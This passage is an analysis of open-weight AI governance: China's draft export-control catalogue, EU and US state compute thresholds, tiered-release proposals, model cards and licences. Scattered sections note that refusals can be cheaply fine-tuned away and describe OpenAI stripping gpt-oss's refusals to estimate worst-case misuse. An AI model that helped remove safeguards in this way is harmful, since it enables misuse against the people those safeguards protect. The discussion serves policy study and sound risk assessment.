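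Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. Companies could not export six of them and would need a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The six prohibited items include some AI tools for writing malicious code, models that a company trains on China's "core data" and then offers as a service, and advanced agents intended mainly for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. "Core data" is the Chinese legal term for the information most important to national security and the economy.

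"Important data" is a wider and less sensitive category. The Straits Times describes it as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A company would need a licence to export a model trained on it, even if the data itself stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. The first applies if the public could already get the data lawfully. The second applies if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data the developer used, did not substantially improve core research in the field and does not reappear in the model's answers, and if the developer took suitable security measures.

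For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a 0.1% allowance is 30 billion tokens, several times the text of English Wikipedia. Compliance would be difficult to verify because only the developer knows what went into the training data, and even the developer may not have checked every web page against the government's categories.

The entry most relevant to open-weight models concerns the "core technology" of large models. This includes weights, source code, architecture and important checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. A model would need a licence if it met any one of these tests:

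- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain public evaluations

Reports differ on whether one test is enough. The Bloomberg article in The Straits Times refers to models trained on important data "and containing at least 2 trillion parameters", or ranking in the top ten, which suggests that a model must meet both of the first two conditions. The lawyers who have analysed the draft think one test is enough. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) says "any one of three tests", and ChinaTalk and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) agree. So do Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who list the draft's technical annex among their sources and treat important data as a separate entry. Bloomberg seems to have combined two entries. The difference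 matters because, if both conditions were required, a company could avoid the control on a huge model by showing that it had used no important data.

### How the three tests would work

The training-compute test currently catches nothing. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that.

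The test based on size is stricter for Chinese developers because many of them use a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into parts and runs only a few of them for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the number of weights in use × the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 3 trillion weights that uses 60 billion for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the limit. If the same model used all its weights for every token, it would need 7.2 × 10^26. A rule that counted only operations would miss some very large and capable models.

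ChinaTalk points out that developers could avoid a licence requirement based on the number of weights by building a model with 1.9 trillion. By its count, only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 are over the limit. Three are from the Qwen and Kimi families, and the fourth is Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The number should grow, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

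The top-ten test is much vaguer. ChinaTalk lists overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency among the possible rankings, and the draft does not name an organisation to compile them. Rankings often differ, and a small model might be in the top ten for one narrow skill. According to Akin, the test uses the model's rank at the time of export, so a model outside the top ten when its developer signs a contract could be in it by the delivery date.

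If the safety ranking rewards strong safeguards, a developer that improved its safeguards could become subject to licensing, while a competitor with weak ones could export freely. The usage ranking has some connection to defaults, since a model that handles many requests probably delivers its defaults to many people. But the draft would use this ranking only to decide who needs a licence, not to assess what the model tells them.

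Under one of the smaller entries, Akin reports, companies would need a licence to export high-performing technology for translating Chinese and China's minority languages. If developers responded by leaving their best Tibetan or Uyghur translation out of foreign versions, users abroad would get a model that handled those languages worse. Nothing suggests that the entry is meant to do this, and it may cover only specialised translation systems.

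### Automatic licences and online services

China's commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open source, and its draft additions to the country's export-control catalogue make large exceptions for it. In official answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says it plans to exclude technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies that want to open-source a restricted technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they applied.

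National Law Review warns that a first release is not "already public", so a developer would have to apply before uploading a new model that met one of the tests. The American exclusion, by contrast, covers publishing itself. An automatic licence may take very little time, but it gives officials advance notice of each major release and a procedure they could later tighten.

The ministry has not yet explained who qualifies or how to apply. It should clarify whether publishing only the weights counts as open-sourcing a technology, since most Chinese developers keep their training data and code private. The automatic licence probably covers weights-only releases, because Chinese reports often call such models "open source" and a narrower reading would undermine the stated purpose.

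The control on large models does not cover online access. A foreign customer could use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without the Chinese developer needing an export licence, because the weights stay where they are. The developer would need a licence to move the weights to a foreign data centre, although the ministry says the licence could be automatic for the developer's own cloud servers. The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite view of online access in its June order to Anthropic.

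| | US control on weights | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion weights or a top-ten ranking |
| Weights already public | No licence | No licence |
| Publishing for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence planned |
| Use over the internet | Not covered by the control on weights | Not covered |
| Status | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Draft, with registration already in force |

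The consultation ran until 15 November. The licence requirements are proposals until a final catalogue takes effect, and the final terms may differ. But since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology. etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that this applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations, and the rule also covers exports already in progress.

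Registration is a filing, not a request for permission, as National Law Review notes. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license. The form has fields for the recipient, destination and price, which make sense for a sale but not for a free download open to anyone. It also has a space for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may be meant for open-source releases, but companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to file.

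The ownership condition covers another way for technology to leave a country, through the sale of the company that holds it. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later forced the companies to undo the deal. Under the draft, a similar sale could need an export licence even if nobody copied any files to a foreign server.

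### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3 would be a restricted model because it has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, and exceeding 2 trillion is enough by itself. It has not reached 10^26 operations, if the estimates that ChinaTalk cites are right. It might be in the world's top ten on some measure, but it does not need to meet either of these other tests to be restricted.

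However, Moonshot had already published K3's weights when the draft came out, so those files are exempt. Anything Moonshot kept back, such as its training code and earlier checkpoints, is not exempt. Moonshot's options would depend on what it sent abroad and how.

| What Moonshot might do | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Leave the published weights online | No licence |
| Let foreign customers use K3 through its API | No licence |
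| Put an unpublished version on its own cloud servers in Singapore | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Send an unpublished version to a bank in Singapore | Licence |
| Publish a new version of similar size | Licence, automatic under the current plan |
| Export a version trained on core data | Prohibited |

Suppose the bank in Singapore wants a version of K3 that Moonshot has trained on financial documents. If Moonshot sends the weights, it needs an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If Moonshot runs the model in China and lets the bank connect over the internet, it doesn't need a licence, but the bank has to send its documents to China. The bank could also download the public version of K3 and train it itself, without needing anything from the Chinese government. It would then have better control over its data and the model's answers.

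The draft also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, but doesn't define "lightweight". K3 would almost certainly not qualify, because it would take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight. But Moonshot could use K3's answers to train a model with 8 billion weights. This model would be far below the size limit and would need a licence only if it met another test, such as ranking in the top ten for some skill. If the training data included K3's political refusals, the small model could learn them, as in Naseh and colleagues' experiment, and Moonshot could then export it without a licence.

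The draft covers technology moving from China to other countries. Anysphere already holds its own copy of Kimi K2.5 in the US, so nothing in the draft would prevent the company from training that copy further.

### What would happen if the releases stopped

Before the draft appeared, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster said that withdrawing a model after its release would have no practical effect, because copies would still be online. The same would be true of an American order to withdraw a released model.

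Webster thinks developers might still remove models from their main pages to show they were complying. Someone who wanted an old version of Qwen would then have to get it from a stranger's upload, and the stranger might have altered it. Anyone who had recorded the original file's hash could check the upload against it. A company that relies on a Chinese model should probably keep its own copy of the weights, along with the hash and licence.

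A halt to new releases would be more serious. Webster says it would affect users everywhere because Chinese labs provide practically all of the up-to-date open models. This slightly overstates their share, since American and French companies publish weights too, but the Chinese models are popular because they are good and cheap to run. Airbnb's assistant would still work after a halt, but over the following years its model would fall further behind newer ones and its information would become outdated. Airbnb could supply current facts by putting documents in the prompt, but it would have to find and fix any security weaknesses itself.

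The defaults in the last published versions would also last longer if releases stopped. Normally, a developer releases a better model every few months and many users switch to it, so the developer can correct bad answers or improve security, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.2. Without new releases, people would keep building derivatives of the same weights. They could remove unwanted refusals by fine-tuning, as Perplexity did with R1, but each company would have to notice the problem and fix it, or find someone who had.

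Some users would move to the developers' online services, because the draft does not restrict them. National Law Review advises foreign companies that a contract for a hosted service may be easier to fulfil than one that requires delivery of the weights. Switching to an API could make the political restrictions worse, because customers could face the developer's filters as well as the restrictions in the weights, and could no longer retrain the model.

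None of the tests in the American rule or the Chinese draft concerns how a model answers questions. Under the draft, a heavily censored model with 1.9 trillion weights could leave China without a licence if it stayed out of the top-ten rankings, while an uncensored one with 2.1 trillion would need permission. A licensing system could change defaults only if officials used it to demand changes before a release. Webster recommends watching for signs that published models contain limits the government has required. The draft's automatic licences don't appear to require such limits. If officials did require them, Chinese developers would probably have to strengthen the restrictions in their weights, and people abroad would download those restrictions with every new model.

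## At what threshold should releasing weights bring duties?

A release threshold depends on the model itself, unlike export controls, which depend on where the weights are going. It applies before the developer publishes the weights. A developer whose model is above the threshold takes on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. Under some proposals, the developer could not publish the weights at all.

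Some thresholds depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Others depend on tested capability, such as how much a model helps someone trying to break into a computer network. Both are meant to pick out the few models that could do serious harm, so regulators can leave most developers alone.

### What the two kinds of threshold measure

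Models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute is also convenient for lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can often work it out from published figures.

But training compute is only a rough guide to danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the link between compute and capability changes as developers learn to train more efficiently. Moonshot's report *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. If so, a model built like K3 with 8 × 10^24 FLOP might match one built like K2 with 2 × 10^25, but a legal threshold of 10^25 would cover only the model built like K2.

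Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but a model that fails a test might pass it after some fine-tuning. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. Zhang (2026), who quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that companies mostly set capability thresholds themselves, in voluntary safety policies. Nearly all of these policies have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

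Voluntary thresholds bind only the company that sets them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### The EU's two lines

The EU AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is low enough that a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens exceeds it, at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

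Providers of these models must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties if the provider publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. A provider outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there if it meets these conditions. Under the guidelines' strict definition of "free and open-source", a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, bans commercial use or makes large users obtain a separate licence.

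The provider also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can argue that its model is less dangerous than the compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

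### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. In California, anyone who trains a model above that level must publish a basic report when releasing it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's legislature rewrote its law to resemble California's, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

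| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line for the strictest duties | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

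None of the three laws bans developers from publishing the weights of a model above its threshold. New York came closest with the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this provision. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop the provider from offering it in the EU but wouldn't remove copies already downloaded.

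### Where Kimi K2.5 falls

Kimi K2.5, the model Anysphere used as the base for Composer 2, is a useful example of how these thresholds work. A rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per weight needed to process a token and about four more needed to calculate how to adjust that weight.

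K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token. Moonshot trained its predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The later report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that the company took a nearly finished version of K2 and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, then on about 0.7 trillion tokens of longer material. That makes roughly 31 trillion in all:

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (31 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

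| Legal line | Level | K2.5's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 60 times the line |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 60% of the line |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 6% of the line |

The estimate leaves out post-training, which also counts towards the legal totals. To reach the EU's upper threshold, Moonshot would have had to use another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on post-training, two-thirds as much as it used for all earlier training. That is possible but would be a lot, so K2.5 is probably a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk. Its licence requires very large products to credit Kimi. The guidelines would probably allow this, so Moonshot can likely claim the open-source exemption.

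Kimi K3 has probably crossed the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP and lost the exemption. It uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for K2 alone. K3 might have lost the exemption anyway, because Moonshot wants a share of the revenue from other companies that host its models, as Graham Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

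The state laws are unlikely to apply to either model. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, California's reporting duties covered none of the Chinese models that American companies could download by 20 October.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For K2.5, that threshold is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training the whole model on another 10 trillion tokens. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about two months to do this. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost roughly $2.8 million.

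If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model like K2.5, this would lower the limit by a factor of 60, to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company planning a large modification therefore has a good reason to do the calculation above.

Anysphere appears to be well over the limit for becoming a provider. The company has said that the Kimi base took only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. If the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, Anysphere added about 1.8 × 10^25, which is nine times the limit. The total of 2.4 × 10^25 would also put Composer 2 above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the base model is probably below it. The company's figure comes from an unaudited public remark, but it would have to be far off for Anysphere to fall under the provider limit.

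Most changes to a model's defaults use far too little compute to reach the limit. Retraining K2.5 to stop censoring Chinese topics, using 40,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, would take about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or around 1/130,000 of the limit. Training it to censor more would take just as little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot, because modifications that remove safeguards also need very little compute.

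A limit low enough to catch such changes would turn thousands of hobbyists and small firms into regulated providers. Even a modifier that crosses the limit only has to document its own changes and new training data. If the way Composer 2 answers questions about Taiwan came from Moonshot's training, Anysphere's documentation could be complete without explaining it.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with the model. Since users can train refusals away, the researchers removed them first, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on relevant tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

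Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. It cited these results in its decision to publish.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the top models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts. Zhang reads OpenAI's report as concluding that the release could add new biological risk, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The scores can also support the opposite view, since gpt-oss added little if rival open models were already this good. Even so,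 the public could already download several models that came close to experts on part of a dangerous task.

OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most criminals, so their estimate was probably too high for an attacker in 2025. It may be too low for later attackers, who can use better training methods on the same weights. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Still, its method is a much better test of an open-weight model than checking how often the original version refuses.

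### Marginal risk, and how it adds up

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an estimate of marginal risk, which Zhang defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already available. Considering marginal risk prevents pointless restrictions. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one does little to stop them and deprives honest users of it.

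How much risk a release adds depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose a new open model is no better at hacking than a closed one. Publishing it could still add a lot of risk, because the closed model's developer can watch for attacks and cancel accounts. Comparing it only with other open models avoids this problem, but each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk could add up.

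If a 100-point test measured how much a model helps with a cyberattack, every developer might agree to publish a model only if it scored no more than 2 points above the best open model available. If the best open model scored 50 at the start, ten releases could raise the top score to 70, although nobody had approved a total increase of 20 points.

Developers could prevent this by agreeing on a fixed limit, say 60, whatever other models were available. But the limit would have to hold from the start, because once one developer published a model that scored 70, stopping the others from doing the same would achieve much less. A fixed limit therefore needs the cooperation of nearly every leading developer, including those in China, while one company can apply a marginal test alone.

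In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that small increases can compound and want developers to review the cumulative trend regularly. But they recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, an open model would face less scrutiny even if its dangerous abilities stayed the same.

### Proposals to release models in tiers

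Several proposals would replace the choice between publishing and withholding a model with a series of steps. In an early example from 2025, Özcan and colleagues argued that developers should open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They also proposed judging small and large models separately, because some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others.

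Toh and Jain's plan from September 2026 has three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and deliberately limited abilities. Research and business models would carry more conditions, such as checks on users' identities, as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful models, and the public could not download their weights. An independent body would assign each model to the highest tier it reached on any of four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. An agent that could acquire resources for itself would move towards the top tier even if its test scores were modest.

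The plan protects against dangerous abilities but applies the least scrutiny to the models that students use. A school chatbot in the bottom tier would have open weights and untracked users, and nobody would have to check how it described the Tiananmen Square massacre. A slanted answer from that chatbot could matter more than one from a powerful model that engineers use to design aircraft parts.

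Tse and colleagues published their framework in November as a joint project of the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green models with basic safety measures, need to restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should hold back red ones until they have reassessed them.

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could cope with the harm. An open model reaches a given level of danger at a lower capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. The framework gives no formula for combining these judgements, so two developers could reasonably place the same model in different zones.

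Its example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. According to the company, selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the weights last. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and lets a developer stop if testers find something serious, but publishing the weights is still irreversible. Staging also makes the strength of the safeguards important, and the House committees reported that $4,400 was enough to remove most refusals from a recent Z.AI model. By the framework's reasoning, safeguards that weak should do little to move a model into a safer zone.

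### Signs of tiering in China

Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, suggested three levels of control similar to those in the other two plans at a May roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

| Proposal | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
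| Toh and Jain | Open weights | Open or restricted, depending on capability | No public download |
| Tse and colleagues | Full release | Staged or restricted release | Release suspended |
| Chen Bing | Filing with a regulator | Security assessment and export controls | In principle, no open release |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public. None of this was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. The commerce ministry's October draft divides AI technology into free, licensed and prohibited exports, but it is much milder than Chen's plan because open-source releases get automatic licences.

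Beijing also has reasons to keep releases open. Foreign developers improve Chinese models at no cost to China, and domestic chipmakers can design their products around published weights. Cheung and Wang add that government and military users can run the models offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off. Webster expects officials to step in only when security risks they can't reduce outweigh these benefits. Because Chinese models are thought to be about six months behind the best American ones, officials may expect dangerous surprises to happen in the United States first.

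He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds. China already monitors its internet closely, and its models have some political censorship built into their weights. If he is right, the censorship that foreign users download with a model is part of why Beijing is comfortable with its release. A tier system aimed at weapons and hacking would not affect that censorship, and the separate rules on generative AI would still encourage it.

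### Would restrictions hide development?

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as Toh and Jain recount. It recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor models and act if they became more dangerous. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had set up federal reporting for training runs above 10^26 operations, which removed one way of monitoring models. The 2024 conclusion was about the models of its time and does not show that restrictions would be a mistake now.

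Gomes argues that restricting access would push people towards foreign hosts, informal copies and smuggled chips, where regulators would see less. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using banned public AI tools.

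In both examples people evade restrictions, but not restrictions on publishing weights. An office worker can open a banned chatbot in seconds, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips and months of work. A large company would find it hard to train one secretly and would gain little from a model it couldn't advertise. The smuggling case is more relevant because it shows that some developers will break the law to get chips.

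Gomes's argument is stronger when rules differ between countries. If the US stopped its companies from publishing powerful models and China did not, users would download more Chinese models and get different defaults. American regulators would lose influence over testing before release. Gomes accepts that restrictions work better when people have a supervised alternative, such as affordable access to a monitored cloud service.

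Gomes would rather build controls into chips, which could record training runs or limit the computing available to unverified users. These controls might expose a large secret training run. They would be much less useful against someone removing a model's safeguards, which takes so little computing that only an extremely low limit would stop it. Recording every small run would mean monitoring many ordinary researchers, and he lists civil liberties among the problems to solve.

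### Why these thresholds miss most defaults

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include some political defaults, since it covers harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole" that can spread widely. But the EU's voluntary code for developers concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to politics, but it is mainly about a model's power to influence people. A summary that leaves out a massacre might fall outside that category, because it can misinform readers without persuading them of anything.

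The same gap appears in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI. Tse and colleagues warn that "embedded biases" in one popular open model can spread to many products, as political defaults do. But their red lines cover large-scale persuasion along with cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, so a model could omit every criticism of a government and still be rated green.

For defaults, the number of people a model reaches matters more than its peak ability. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can consider reach when deciding whether to treat a model as having systemic risk. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test suits a company that sells accounts, but a firm that downloads Qwen doesn't have to register with Alibaba, and neither do the firm's customers.

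Two smaller duties are more useful here. California requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to list the languages a model supports when they release it, but the list doesn't show how well the model handles each one. The EU requires developers, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of training data for models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. The summary must name the main sources and the most heavily used web domains, so researchers could look for signs that a model learned from a lot of state media.

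Regulators could add a short test of defaults at that lower level, using Liu and colleagues' country-swapping method. If developers had to publish the results with the weights, a bank choosing between two small models could compare their defaults, which FLOP counts don't measure.

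## Can developers govern later users through documents, licences and built-in safeguards?

Even without a regulator's order, a developer can use the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model on a site such as Hugging Face, to tell deployers how its model answers political questions. It can also attach a licence that limits what people may do with the weights, or train the model to be hard to alter. All three measures have to work without the developer's help after release.

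### What model cards leave out

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety information. But the warnings were often too general to use. A card might say that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. The amount of detail depended on the developer and had almost nothing to do with the model's popularity. Meta and Google generally disclosed more than Qwen.

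The survey probably overstates how much the cards cover, because it relied on keywords. It counted 256 cards as covering chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, but the keywords for that category include "capabilities", so a card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would qualify. None of the keywords concerns refusals, censorship or politics, so the survey can't show how many cards disclose them.

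Model cards rarely disclose in a standard way which other models supplied training answers or replaced human raters. This gap, which Chae and colleagues call hidden heritage, is the one that matters most for defaults.

A proposed "safety card" would name the exact parent model, any other model whose outputs or ratings shaped the training, and the tests the developer ran. It overlaps with an AI bill of materials but also covers observed behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request when a user rephrases it. Each card would apply to one release, and anyone who changed the model would have to update or replace the card. The section on bias covers race, gender and age but not politics. The card deals with language differences mainly through a box that developers tick if they haven't tested safety systematically across languages.

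### An entry for political refusals and languages

The research on defaults suggests what the missing entry should contain. For an imaginary model, it might look like this.

| Field | Example | Why a deployer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy tested | 8-bit file, identified by its hash | Compression can bring refusals back |
| Setup | Weights run locally with no filters or system prompt | The developer's own app may add restrictions |
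| Questions | 70 tasks in four versions: China, the US, India and an invented country | Changing only the country separates political limits from general caution |
| Repetition | 20 attempts at each question in each language | A model's answers vary |
| Refusals in English | China 41%, US 3%, India 5%, invented country 4% | One overall average would hide the difference |
| Refusals in Arabic | China 52%, US 6%, India 6%, invented country 7% | English results may not carry over |
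| Omissions | Share of listed facts missing from answers about 50 events | A model can answer fluently and leave out the main point |
| Untested languages | Swahili, Vietnamese | The model may write a language that nobody has checked |

For omissions, the developer could publish its list of facts so that others can dispute it. The entry should also give accuracy scores for each language.

Developers might not report all this honestly. Chae and colleagues accept that companies may disclose selectively, and suggest independent audits and checks by hosting sites. A Chinese developer could also break the rules by publishing a list of the banned subjects its model avoids, and American developers might not want to advertise a partisan lean. Hosting sites could get around both problems by showing outsiders' test results next to the developer's model card.

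Another objection is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost a lot and inform few people. Chae and colleagues reply that people who read model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. That is true of a software firm choosing a model for a bank, but not of the bank's customers. Length is a more serious problem, since the proposed card runs to several pages and someone sharing a model they fine-tuned over a weekend is unlikely to complete it. A hosting site could run the country-swapping test automatically on popular uploads, so small developers wouldn't have to.

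### How use policies bind, or fail to bind

An acceptable-use policy lists things people may not do with a model, such as commit fraud or break the law. The survey counted such policies for only 106 of the 500 models. These policies regulate what users do, so they have little effect on what a model says by default. Someone who used Llama to run a disinformation campaign would break Meta's policy, but a bank that unknowingly passed on a slanted answer probably would not. Meta's policy for Llama 4 also requires deployers to disclose known dangers to their users, but a deployer that never tested for political defaults wouldn't know of any to disclose.

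Whether a use policy has legal force depends largely on the model's licence. About 61% of the models had permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change and sell a model if they keep certain notices. Restricted licences, such as Meta's for Llama, make the use policy part of the terms.

A firm that fine-tunes Llama accepts terms that include Meta's usage policy, and Meta can end its licence if it breaks them. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Most Qwen models use Apache 2.0, which already grants broad rights and lists the conditions for passing the model on, so the separate policy probably doesn't bind firms that fine-tune them. A derivative can inherit terms from more than one company. DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence, but anyone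 who uses one built on Llama must also follow Meta's terms.

Even restricted licences may be hard to enforce. They rely heavily on copyright, which normally requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether model weights qualify. If they don't, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and someone who downloaded a copy uploaded by a stranger might never have agreed to a contract. American courts are also sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to enforce such terms because the customer had not had adequate notice of them.

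Chae and colleagues have drafted a version of Apache 2.0 that includes Meta's use policy and lets the developer end the licence after a serious breach. Developers who adopted it could no longer call their models open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids limits on fields of use.

Stronger licences could also protect defaults that deployers want to change. If a licence banned content that "harms national unity", for example, a company that retrained the model to discuss Taiwan freely might be in breach. The major policies in the survey don't appear to go that far, but DeepSeek's restrictions include "inappropriate" uses, a term vague enough that it could be read to cover such retraining.

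### What a credit clause reveals

The credit clause that covers Composer 2's base model dates from July 2025, when Moonshot added it to the MIT licence for Kimi K2. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to show the credit on their user interface, and it also applies to derivatives. About two days after K2 came out, Maffulli (2025) raised the clause on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires products to show a credit or logo.

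A credit on the screen is much more useful to customers than a licence file they won't open. But the thresholds exclude most products, and the wording is ambiguous. Suppose a bank uses Kimi for a support assistant that has 3 million users and earns no revenue. If the "product" is the assistant, the bank doesn't have to name Kimi. If it is the whole banking app, the revenue might be high enough to require a credit. If the bank used Kimi to summarise customers' complaints, customers wouldn't see a credit anyway, because only staff would see the tool's interface. The clause also might not cover a model trained on Kimi's answers, which may not legally be a derivative work.

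The bank may not know about the condition. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on a copy of the model to include the licence text, but a software firm that runs a Kimi derivative on its own servers sends the bank only the model's answers, so the bank may never see the licence.

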